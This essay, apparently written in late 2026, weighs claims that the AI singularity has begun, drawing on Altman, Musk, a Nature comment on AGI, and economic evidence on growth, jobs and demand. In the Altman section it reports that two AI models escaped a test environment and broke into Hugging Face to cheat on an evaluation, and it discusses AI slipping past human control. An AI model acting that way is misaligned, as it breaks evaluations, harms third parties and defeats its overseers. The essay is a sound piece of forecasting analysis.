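### The industrial revolution as the singularity

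In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, a short 2010 blog post, the statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote that the singularity has already happened, that people call it the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918.

Shalizi found the features that people expect of a singularity in the nineteenth century. Technology grew exponentially, but so unpredictably that even geniuses could not extrapolate it far. Social organisation, the natural environment and the way people thought all changed profoundly. Distance and time stopped limiting people as they always had, and people embraced the fusion of humanity and machines. Vast, inhuman systems for processing information appeared and kept expanding. He identified these systems as markets and bureaucracies, rather than the computers usual in science fiction.

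Shalizi called this a "semi-crank pet notion", but the economic historian Brad DeLong defended it in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013). He argued that before 1800 an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning, so historians could treat it as background. Since then, he argued, changes in how people produce and consume things have driven the rest of history. Hanson's growth eras also support the claim that the break was enormous.

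The weak point of Shalizi's argument is his list of features. It omits two that Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, of the University of Sydney, identify in Vinge's account of the singularity: machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and it repeatedly improves itself. Riemer and Peter (2026) were arguing against a different claim in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. Shalizi concedes that markets and bureaucracies "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence".

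Shalizi could answer that Ulam's "essential singularity" did not involve thinking machines either, which is a fair point about the word. Hardly anyone in 1776 could have foreseen life in 1918, and the nineteenth century is a good example of accelerating change, though not of an intelligence explosion.

Even if everyone agreed to call the industrial revolution the singularity, forecasters would have no reason to change their dates, because the label doesn't affect whether a company will have an automated coder by 2028. The argument that the singularity was the industrial revolution may even make another transformation easier to believe in, since the arrival of farming did not prevent that of industry.

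The historical case still shows how hard it is to date such a change precisely. DeLong dates the break to 1776–1914, but he also divides the change into a stage from 1750 to 1870 that opened up the possibilities and one from 1870 to 2010 that set the patterns. He adds that at least a quarter of the people alive in 2013 lived much as their pre-industrial ancestors had. If historians with all the evidence can reasonably say the same transformation ended in 1870, 1918 or 2010, a forecaster can't date a future one to the year without a much tighter definition.

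### What Altman and Musk claim

In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay published in June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He said that AI systems were already smarter than people in many ways, that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day, and that scientists were reporting that AI had made them two or three times more productive. Most importantly, researchers were using AI to build better AI. Altman called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but acknowledged that it was not the same as AI rewriting its own code without help. He also described an economic loop in which revenue from AI pays for the data centres that run more of it.

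Altman's argument assumes that a takeoff has started once such a loop exists, however weak. But a loop leads to an explosion only if each improvement brings about at least one more, and he offered no evidence that AI research had reached that point.

In *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff*, the blogger prinz (2026) thinks Altman meant something more specific, that OpenAI had found a path to automating its own research. OpenAI had released Codex, its coding agent, a few weeks before Altman's essay. That October it announced that it aimed to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. prinz infers Altman's meaning from timing and other circumstantial evidence, so this reading may be wrong, but it would turn a vague claim into one that people can check.

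Altman's later statements seem to conflict. In July 2026 he said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). On another podcast in December he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. He may have meant two different events, since in December he described full recursive self-improvement as a button that nobody had yet pushed.

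Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, said in January 2026 that "we have entered the technological singularity" (LaPresse, 2026). He argued that better algorithms, chips and data were making AI grow exponentially. Exponential growth is very weak evidence for his claim, because an exponential curve has no point at which a singularity begins. Later that month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he predicted that AI could surpass human intelligence as early as 2026 (Umeh, 2026).

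The dates for some of the two men's predictions have arrived. Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, traces how Musk's predicted date for AGI changed. The table also includes OpenAI's two research goals.

| Prediction | Source | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2025 | Musk, 2024 | Missed; he then said 2026 |
| Systems that find novel insights, probably in 2026 | Altman, June 2025 | Correct |
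| A research "intern" by September 2026 | OpenAI, October 2025 | Depends on the definition |
| AI that surpasses human intelligence, possibly in 2026 | Musk, January 2026 | True of some kinds of work, not all |
| Robots that do real-world tasks, possibly in 2027 | Altman, June 2025 | Not yet due |
| A fully automated AI researcher by March 2028 | OpenAI, October 2025 | Not yet due |

Altman deserves credit for the second prediction. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), OpenAI had said by August 2026 that its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Progress on more famous problems followed. The intern is harder to judge. Lukasz Kaiser, an OpenAI researcher, described it as a system that could take a fairly clear idea and make it run fast on a given set of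 machines. The goal was within reach by that modest standard, since Claude Mythos Preview could already greatly speed up a training program in April.

Altman and Musk both benefit if people believe them. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" and treats his essay partly as an attempt to persuade. Musk made his January claim as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round, and Electrek suspects him of using AI to distract from Tesla's falling sales. Altman's July remark came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Riemer and Peter object that treating such an incident as an awakening excuses a gross security failure.

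The claim may still be true, but for these reasons the two men's confidence adds little to the evidence they cite. Altman's December remarks carry somewhat more weight because he called for limits on recursive self-improvement, which could slow his own company. But *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wants AI companies to agree on these limits, so the limits would also slow OpenAI's rivals.

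The best reply to Altman is that AI's self-improvement still depends on people. Riemer and Peter explain that a model's internal settings are fixed once training ends. The models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. Making them smarter takes another training run, with new data and thousands of chips. AI contributes to that work, but people set it up and start it. Axios notes that people also still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

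The fixed settings matter less than they seem to, because Good's ultraintelligent machine only had to design a better successor, not change itself. METR later estimated that AI had helped to roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic, which suggests that each generation of models is already speeding up work on the next. But Riemer and Peter are right that people are still part of this process, and METR's estimate doesn't show that the process would continue without them.

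They also object that AI can't "surpass" people because intelligence has no single scale. AI drafts contracts better than nearly everyone but fails at things any child can do. This objection is a good reason to distrust Musk's forecast, which gave no test of surpassing human intelligence, but it doesn't prevent forecasting a superhuman AI researcher. A company can prefer AI to its best research team without ranking their intelligence.

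If Altman is right, we have passed one milestone, the point at which AI began to speed up AI research noticeably. The automated coder, the superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence are still to come, and people can disagree about their dates as much as before. Other industry leaders make a similar claim more cautiously. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind speaks of "standing in the foothills of the singularity", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers the term "the AI exponential".

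### Begun and irreversible

The phrase "event horizon" makes the claim sound stronger than the evidence for it. Nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can come back, but Vinge and Kurzweil focused on a different property, that nobody can see past it. Altman mentioned the event horizon and the start of takeoff in the same sentence, and Musk described the singularity as "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". The phrase can therefore mean that a process has begun, that nobody can foresee its outcome, or that nobody can stop it.

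A process that has begun may never finish. The feedback loop between population and technology ran for many centuries, then broke in the 1960s. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is therefore evidence that the process has begun, but it doesn't settle whether people could slow or stop it.

On that question, the sceptics have the better evidence. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the technology executive Robert Szczerba accepts that a gentle singularity may have begun but sees "no evidence that machines have entered a runaway cycle beyond human control". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus adds that people can still switch AI off. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech points out that OpenAI was able to shut down the models that attacked Hugging Face. Altman has also called for limits,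 which makes sense only if people can still impose them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom told Business Insider, in remarks later carried by The Week, that someone falling into a large black hole would not notice crossing the event horizon. People might likewise lose the ability to stop AI while everyday life seemed normal. This shows that people could take an irreversible step without noticing, but not that they have.

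People who are able to switch AI off may also be unwilling to. Marcus thinks greed is the main reason they don't. If competition between companies and countries ensured that nobody ever would, the process would be irreversible in practice, even though every machine could still be switched off. Faster progress inside AI companies is no evidence either way about whether people would switch AI off, because that depends on what governments, companies and voters would do.

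### Whether AI has already reached human level

A separate argument is based on what AI can do now rather than on self-improvement. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued that it does.

They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. No individual is good at everything, so they don't require perfection or mastery of every field. They also don't require a body, a human-like way of thinking, or superhuman abilities. They then argue that people judge each other's intelligence from behaviour alone and should judge machines the same way.

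Erika Johnson, in an account for the university, describes the three levels of evidence they use:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a test by other researchers at the university in 2025, people judged the model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- Expert level: gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
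- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people achieve.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the best AI meets the first two levels. They don't require machines to meet the third because they don't require it of people.

Philosophers raised several objections on the day the comment came out, in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin objected to judging by behaviour alone, because a gigantic table that paired every possible question with a suitable answer could in principle pass any written test without being intelligent. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but would need to look harder after learning that the shop was full of convincing fakes. Maudlin considers knowledge of how engineers built an AI system relevant in the same way, so he thinks demanding more of machines than of people is sound reasoning,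 not bias.

Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues seem to shift their definition of general intelligence. They define it by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for tasks that require a body as human-centred bias. They argue that people would call a disembodied alien that communicated by radio intelligent. Story agrees, but replies that the alien would still lack general intelligence by their definition. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the *Nature* comment, objects to another shift, from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence".

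The most important objection for forecasting concerns reliability. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. High test scores are poor evidence of such competence, because developers can train for the tests. They cite medical models that keep answering accurately when key information is missing but become unstable after small changes to the input. They also cite a comparison in which language models often classified news sources as people did, but answered confidently where people held back for lack of evidence.

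In their reply, they dismissed AI's mathematical results as rapid searching and recombination of known techniques. That view is hard to defend now that AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem. But a proof is either right or wrong, so success in mathematics doesn't answer their concern about work with unclear goals and incomplete information.

Maudlin's objection matters much less for predicting a singularity. A giant answer table that could do AI research would speed up AI research as much as a mind would. The prediction depends on whether AI can do the work reliably enough for people to hand it over.

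Chen warns against confusing general intelligence with superintelligence, so the *Nature* comment does not claim that a singularity has begun. Concluding that it has would also require assuming that superintelligence soon follows human-level AI. Most of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected a gap of years or decades.

Accepting the argument would therefore mean that AGI has already arrived, but only under this definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered a much stricter definition, so its median date would not change. If the AI of February 2026 was AGI, ten months have passed without superintelligence, and anyone who expected a takeoff from AGI to superintelligence within weeks was wrong.

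### Whether a gradual change has a date

The remaining argument is that the singularity has no date to forecast, because AI improves a little at a time and no single improvement separates the time before the singularity from the time after it. Altman comes close to this view in the essay in which he announces the start of takeoff. He writes that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and that progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". Kelly made much the same point about exponential curves in 2006. Marcus also doubts that people will ever look back on a single magic moment, though he thinks that if one comes, it won't be this decade.

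If the curve has no break, Altman can't say that takeoff has started unless he chooses some level of progress to count as the start. Forecasters can then estimate when AI reaches that level, as they would any other milestone.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Being inside the cloud is AGI, and being above it is superintelligence. His hikers first notice a faint haze. Visibility gradually falls to eight metres, then starts to improve, and an hour and a half later they all agree that they are above the cloud. Wherever its edge was, they were certainly inside it at one time and above it at another.

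The comparison is limited because people have been above clouds before, whereas nobody has seen superintelligence. But it still shows that the lack of a sharp edge doesn't rule out a date. The hikers could agree to count themselves inside the cloud once visibility fell below ten metres, and then forecast when that would happen.

The faster the change, the less such a choice matters. In Kokotajlo's August estimates, AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies by a factor of 5 after 10 months and 20 after 21 months. Choosing one of these points rather than the other as the start of takeoff moves the date by only 11 months. At a twelfth of that pace, the same choice would move it by about 11 years. The argument from gradual change therefore weakens as takeoff gets faster, and a fast takeoff is the kind that most worries people.

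The lack of a clear starting point matters most to the claim that the singularity has begun, because two people can agree about every fact and still disagree about whether those facts count as the beginning.

Forecasters can avoid much of this trouble by giving several dates instead of one. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people may mean when they talk about timelines. The table adds the kind of evidence that could date each one.

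| Event | What could date it |
|---|---|
| AI gains a particular capability | Tests, or a company's decision to rely on AI instead of its staff |
| AI has a particular effect on the physical world | Statistics on output, employment or health |
| AI takes over AI research, with people no longer involved in practice | Company records of who sets goals and starts training runs |
| The point of no return | Perhaps nothing until later |
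| AIs are visibly in charge | Ordinary observation |
| Everyone is dead | Nobody would be left to record it |

Mowshowitz accepts that several of these would happen gradually. Recursive self-improvement won't have an exact start time, and people would probably lose the ability to change course bit by bit. He still finds it useful to speak of the point at which self-improvement has clearly begun in earnest, when people are less and less involved and progress is accelerating, with enough momentum to continue through what would once have been many years of advances.

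A single date for "the singularity" would combine events that have different probabilities. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and he considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return that year.

The events may not happen in the order listed. People could pass the point of no return before AI was visibly in charge, and AI could take over AI research well before it changed the physical world much. Outsiders would struggle to date most of these events, because companies keep their research records private and a point of no return might go unnoticed at the time. Effects on the physical world are easier to check, since governments already publish figures for output, productivity and employment.

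## Whether economic data show a transition under way

If AI is already transforming the world, the change should eventually appear in statistics on output, productivity, investment and jobs. How soon it appears, and in which figures, depends on how the transformation works.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus worked out what economic data should show if a singularity were approaching. He defines a singularity as a point after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. In his model, whether this happens depends on how easily information can replace the other goods people buy and the other inputs businesses use.

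Suppose that information goods make up 5% of the economy and their output grows by 40% a year, while everything else grows by 1%. The whole economy then grows by about 3% a year (0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 1). If information's share rises to 50%, growth exceeds 20%. But as information goods get cheaper, people may spend less on them and more on restaurant meals and nursing care. If information's share shrinks to 1% as a result, growth falls to 1.4%, even if information output still grows by 40% a year.

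If software and machines can easily replace workers, a business can expand without hiring more people, and its owners can reinvest the profits in more machines. A shortage of labour then no longer limits growth, and most income goes to the owners of capital.

| Measure | If a singularity is approaching | What Nordhaus found for the US |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | No acceleration |
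| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rising slowly |
| Price of information goods | Falls, and their share of spending rises | Little sign that spending was shifting enough |
| Information's share of the capital stock | Rises | Rising slowly |

Five of his seven tests were negative. The other two were positive, but capital's share of income and information's share of capital were rising so slowly that a singularity would still have been about a century away. He concluded that it was not near. A rising capital share is also ambiguous evidence, because a lack of competition between companies can raise it too.

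The AI boom has since strengthened one of the positive results, the rise in information's share of the capital stock. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Jason Furman, 2026) puts US spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. All other private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that the projected US build-out would take an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country's canal, railway or electrification booms took. Information's share of the capital stock should therefore rise faster than before, although AI chips go out of date quickly, so the stock grows more slowly than the spending suggests.

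The evidence on prices is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reports that a given amount of AI output is getting much cheaper, but that the AI boom has raised the prices of memory chips and other things data centres need.

Productivity matters most, because investment shows only what companies expect from AI. Carollo and colleagues found that AI's effect on US productivity growth had been small so far. Productivity had picked up, but probably for reasons that predate the spread of generative AI. They did most of this work in June 2026, so they could have missed a later change. In November, Furman thought AI had begun to raise productivity slightly, but called the signs "debatable and not large".

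### How fast a "slow" takeoff is

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), as quoted by AI Impacts, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. World output now grows by about 3% a year.

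"Slow" is therefore a relative term, which Nick Bostrom had used for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because people usually work out how to build a slightly worse version of a technology before the best one. He therefore expects somewhat weaker AI to speed up growth enormously before the most powerful kind is built.

The forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how little warning the growth figures could give even then. It treats AI as a perfect substitute for human work, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Adding 3% yearly growth in human output gives:

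| Year, counted from when AI output equals human output | AI output as a share of human output | Growth in total output that year |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.4% | 4% |
| −3 | 4% | 6% |
| −2 | 12% | 11% |
| −1 | 34% | 24% |
| 0 | 100% | 53% |
| +1 | 291% | 101% |

Output more than doubles in the four years to year 0, so this takeoff counts as slow. Yet in five years, annual growth rises from 4%, which could be mistaken for a good year, to over 100%.

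AI seems to be well short of the table's first row. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualized revenue of about $30 billion at the end of 2025, or roughly 0.03% of world output. If that share tripled every year, it would reach 1.4% in three to four years. Revenue is a poor measure of what AI produces, partly because many people use it for free. But even if the true figure were ten times as high, AI would reach the first row only about two years sooner. Under these assumptions, growth in 2026 should therefore be ordinary, which is also what someone who expects no takeoff would predict.

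The definition is also slow to apply. If growth jumped to 19% in January 2027 and stayed there, the four-year doubling would not be complete until the end of 2030.

### AI in the output figures

AI has so far affected output mainly through companies' spending on it. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate what GDP would have been if spending on data centres and their equipment had followed its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending exceeded the trend by 1.3% of GDP, but the excess had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

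Imports account for most of the difference. Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra spending went on foreign goods, mainly computers, and buying these adds nothing to domestic output. The stock-market boom that came with the build-out made people richer and more willing to spend, which brings the total effect to about 0.6%. The economy was already near full employment, so higher interest rates offset part of the extra demand by discouraging other investment, such as housing.

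These are effects on the level of GDP, not on yearly growth. The extra investment began in mid-2024, so a 0.6% gain amounts to less than 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. Growth would have to be 16 points higher than it is today for a four-year doubling. If spending on data centres kept rising by a further 0.5% of GDP each year, the build-out alone would have raised GDP by about 0.7% by the end of 2028. Most of the effect would reverse if the build-out stopped and the gains in AI shares disappeared.

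Furman offers this as the result of one model. He deliberately leaves out any productivity gains from AI, so the model can't show that such gains are small. But the result does mean that the present boost to GDP isn't evidence of a transition, since spending the same money on other imported equipment would have had a similar effect.

### Missing white-collar jobs

The labour market offers stronger hints. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept to its path from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think this is mostly because companies stopped hiring, rather than because they laid people off. They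 name AI as a possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree.

AI is unlikely to have started the fall in hiring, because in April 2023 GPT-4 was a month old and could reliably handle only very short tasks. AI may still be the reason hiring has not recovered.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, come closer to isolating AI's effect. They used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to employment in less exposed ones, while experienced workers' employment held steady. The fall was concentrated in jobs where AI replaces work rather than assisting with it, and the fall remained when they left out technology companies.

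They also adjusted for anything that affected a whole company, so if high interest rates made a bank cut back everywhere, that would not count towards the 16%. This makes interest rates a less convincing explanation, though companies may cut junior office jobs first in any downturn. Carollo and colleagues, looking at the whole economy, judged the effects on jobs "small and somewhat mixed". Both findings can be right, since young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce.

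Companies' own explanations for job cuts are less useful. *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?* (Quiggin, 2026) examines large cuts in Australia. National Australia Bank denied that AI played a part in its cuts, and Quiggin notes that the bank has announced a mass sacking in most years since 2010. The airline Qantas did cite AI, but it was moving 850 jobs to India, which Quiggin considers its usual strategy.

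Even if AI were doing all the work of the 1.5 million missing employees, the economy would be far from explosive growth. Producing the same output without 1.5 million of roughly 160 million American workers would raise output per worker by about 1%, or somewhat more because white-collar workers earn above-average pay. A gain of that size, spread over three and a half years, would be hard to see in the productivity figures. The jobs gap could still matter a great deal to the people affected.

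### Diffusion as the limit

AI's abilities grew much faster in 2026 than its effect on economic output. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but a proof has hardly any direct effect on GDP, which measures what people buy. Any economic benefit would come when engineers use the result to build something that sells. Mathematics is also unusually easy to transform, since a new proof needs no customers, licences or factories.

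The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this gap between ability and effect is normal. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and the slower process of people and organisations adopting those products and changing how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around electric power. "Normal" in this sense includes technologies as important as electricity.

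*AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025) concludes that no level of AI ability would set off sudden economic effects. If a company announced AGI tomorrow, hospitals would still need to test it, retrain staff and decide who is liable for its mistakes. On this view, someone who correctly forecast the date of AGI would still know little about when life would change.

Recent data on AI adoption are mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a survey in which 46% of American adults said they used language models at work by mid-2025, but Carollo and colleagues found a year later that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. People can start using AI long before their employers reorganise work around it. AI companies' revenue far exceeded forecasts in 2025, which is evidence that a transition is under way.

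Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case about when the economy will change, but a much weaker one about when AI companies will reach a given milestone. An intelligence explosion would need only a few companies to adopt AI, and their staff are more eager to use it than almost anyone. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that adoption there has been quick. Slow diffusion elsewhere could delay the effects of a superhuman AI researcher by many years without delaying its arrival.

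### Quiggin's argument from demand

John Quiggin's doubts concern what buyers want. In October 2026, he reprinted his 21-year-old review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* because he thought it already contained the analysis that economists now needed. In the original, *Singularity draft review* (2005), he accepts that computing power might increase a thousandfold in twenty years and asks what people would do with it.

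Computers might do the same things as before at almost no cost, in which case computing would shrink to a negligible part of the economy. Or digital technology might take over one industry after another, each of which would then grow at the pace of computing. This happened in communications around 1990, when technical progress in the kinds of communication that could go digital jumped from 4% or 5% a year to about 70%.

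Which of these happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, written ε, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. Spending on computing is proportional to *p*^(1−ε), where *p* is its price. If computing starts at 5% of all spending, its price falls a thousandfold, and spending on everything else stays the same, the result is:

| Elasticity ε | Change in spending on computing | Computing's final share of spending |
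|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls by three-quarters | 1.3% |
| 1 | None | 5% |
| 1.2 | Rises fourfold | 17% |
| 1.5 | Rises 32-fold | 62% |

Quiggin calls this a knife-edge because growth continues at its usual 3% or so only if the elasticity stays very close to one. He suggests a reason it might stay there. In weather forecasting, each equal improvement takes several times as much computing as the last, so an exponential fall in the cost of computing brings only steady progress. If most problems eventually become like this, cheaper computing would not cause explosive economic growth.

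The elasticity is hard to measure because statisticians adjust prices and quantities for quality. In a comment under Quiggin's *Singularity review repost* (2012), J. W. Mason gave the example of a country that buys a million computers at $1,000 each in each of two successive years. If statisticians decide that the second year's machines are 10% better, they record a lower price and a larger quantity, although buyers spent the same amount on the same number of machines. This adjustment makes the measured elasticity close to one. Mason found that the US stock of computers grew by 3% in dollar value from 2001 to 2011, but by 133% after adjustment for quality. He took this as a sign that computing was becoming nearly free rather than taking over the economy.

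*The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) applies the argument to AI. AI is getting much cheaper and people are using much more of it, but Quiggin doubts that spending will grow enough to repay the investment in data centres. He considers it "a bit more plausible" that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others largely unchanged. Most of the money invested in data centres would then be lost.

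Quiggin acknowledges that his argument doesn't extend to superintelligent agents, which he expects would make AI grow so fast that it takes over the economy. The elasticity for today's AI is a poor guide to demand for AI that could do most jobs, because such AI would be a different product, not just a cheaper one. His argument is a good reason to expect that better AI of the present kind won't cause explosive growth, but it offers little evidence about when a more capable kind will arrive.

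### Why output might respond too late

Daniel Kokotajlo accepts that output may lag far behind AI's abilities, but in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* he treats this as a reason to object to definitions based on growth. These include Christiano's and one by Ajeya Cotra under which transformative AI makes the economy grow ten times as fast. Kokotajlo cares most about the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risks from AI.

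More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, each after a delay. Faster growth requires businesses around the world to adopt the technology. To take control, an AI system would only have to overcome whoever could stop it, which might take much less time. Kokotajlo therefore thinks there is a good chance that the point of no return will come years before growth speeds up, though he accepts that it could come later.

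Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and other peoples could do little to reverse this. Yet growth in world output did not clearly pick up until about 1850. Kokotajlo warns against leaning heavily on the analogy. Another reason for caution is that the conquests took place over two centuries in an economy that grew very slowly regardless, so they hardly show that a transformation lasting a few years would also leave growth unchanged.

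Kokotajlo reports that Christiano was not persuaded. Christiano expects companies to develop and sell AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so AI could speed up the economy in the months or years before a much stronger version exists. However, output may dip at first when a new general-purpose technology arrives, as it did with some earlier ones, because businesses have to pay for reorganisation before they benefit from it.

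Kokotajlo's argument shows that ordinary GDP figures do not rule out a point of no return being close. It gives no reason to think that one is close, since the figures would be the same if AI were decades away from one. Support for that claim has to come from evidence about what AI can do and how people control it.

### Data that could separate the two views

GDP growth over the next two years will probably do little to resolve the disagreement, because those who stress diffusion or demand expect it to stay close to normal, and Kokotajlo would expect the same for a while. A year of 9% world growth, the rate at which output doubles in eight years, would be strong evidence against the view that diffusion takes decades, but slower growth in 2027 would be very weak evidence for that view.

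Economists could test Quiggin's argument sooner by tracking what AI's customers spend. If the price of a given amount of AI keeps falling and customers spend a rising share of their budgets on it, the elasticity is above one. The comparison should use plain dollar amounts, which avoids Mason's problem, and should exclude investors' spending on data centres, which reflects hopes about demand rather than actual demand.

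The most useful figure for testing Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is how long most firms in an industry take to rely on AI for a kind of work once AI can do it. If that delay shrinks from years to months with each new ability, past technologies are a poor guide to AI. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 and productivity growth is still ordinary in 2032, Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the economy. If interest rates fall and companies still don't hire young office workers, AI becomes a much more likely explanation for the gap in the jobs data.

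Kokotajlo could not tell from any of these figures whether people were losing control. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how much work AI does without review inside AI companies, and whether research keeps accelerating as people do less of it. If research slowed once AI had taken over most of the tasks, that would be strong evidence against a fast takeoff, even if GDP had not changed.

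## What an estimated date is worth to those who must decide

Ministers, funders and students have to make decisions about AI long before they could tell from economic data how close a transition is. Knowing the date of the singularity, if it can be known, should change some of these decisions but not others, although some people think it should change none. A short calculation helps to tell which decisions it should change.

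### When a better forecast is worth having

Suppose someone must choose between two projects. The slow one is worth 10 if transformative AI is more than five years away and nothing if it comes sooner. The fast one is worth 4 either way. If *p* is the chance that transformative AI is more than five years away, the slow project is worth 10*p* on average, so it is better when *p* is above 40%. At 80% it is worth 8, twice as much as the fast one.

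Now suppose a forecaster offers to study the question, and the study will move *p* to either 60% or 90%. The slow project would then be worth 6 or 9. Both are more than 4, so the person would choose the slow project whatever the study found, and even an excellent study would be worth nothing for this decision.

A study might move *p* from today's 80% to either 20% or 90%. Weighted by their chances, these must average 80%, so the lower figure has a one-in-seven chance. If *p* fell to 20%, the person would switch to the fast project and gain 2, so the study is worth 2/7, or about 0.3. Someone who could learn the truth for certain would take the slow project in 80% of cases and the fast one in the rest, for an average of 8.8. Certainty is therefore worth 0.8, which is the most any forecast can be worth here.

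The value of certainty depends on where the person starts:

| Chance of more than five years | Value of the best choice now | Value with certainty | What certainty adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 8.8 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 6 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 4 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 4 | 5.2 | 1.2 |

A forecast helps most when someone is choosing between two projects that look about equally good. Two sensible people can therefore disagree about whether timelines deserve attention because only one of them faces a close decision.

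Real projects also tend to produce something useful before they are finished. Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, complains that people abandon work that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster, as if only finished projects counted. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI. In the example, if the slow project is worth 2 even when AI comes early, it is the better choice whenever *p* is above 25%, so fewer forecasts would change the decision.

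### Ord's case for broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates and plan for that whole range, instead of asking whether timelines are short or long.

Ord's main argument against a narrow range is that well-informed people disagree. Anyone who gives one has to assume that experts whose estimates fall outside it are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly, even though an equally good judge would be seeing more clearly half the time. The experts come from different fields, and nobody can weigh all their evidence. Ord also points out that most of them give wide ranges themselves. His own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years. He told Wiblin in July 2026 that his median was still 2038 and that he could not rule out its arrival in nine months.

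The argument supports a wide range better than it supports any particular median. Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 was also wide, but its median was 2030. He put the chance of a wait longer than five years at a little under 50%, while Ord puts it at about 80%. In the example above, both men should choose the slow project, but the decision would be close for Kokotajlo. The choice depends on how much probability falls on each side of five years, and two wide distributions can differ a lot on that.

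Ord warns policymakers against picking whichever credible date is most convenient. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. Ord also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, because he expects it to last until the events arrive, when only crude emergency measures will be left.

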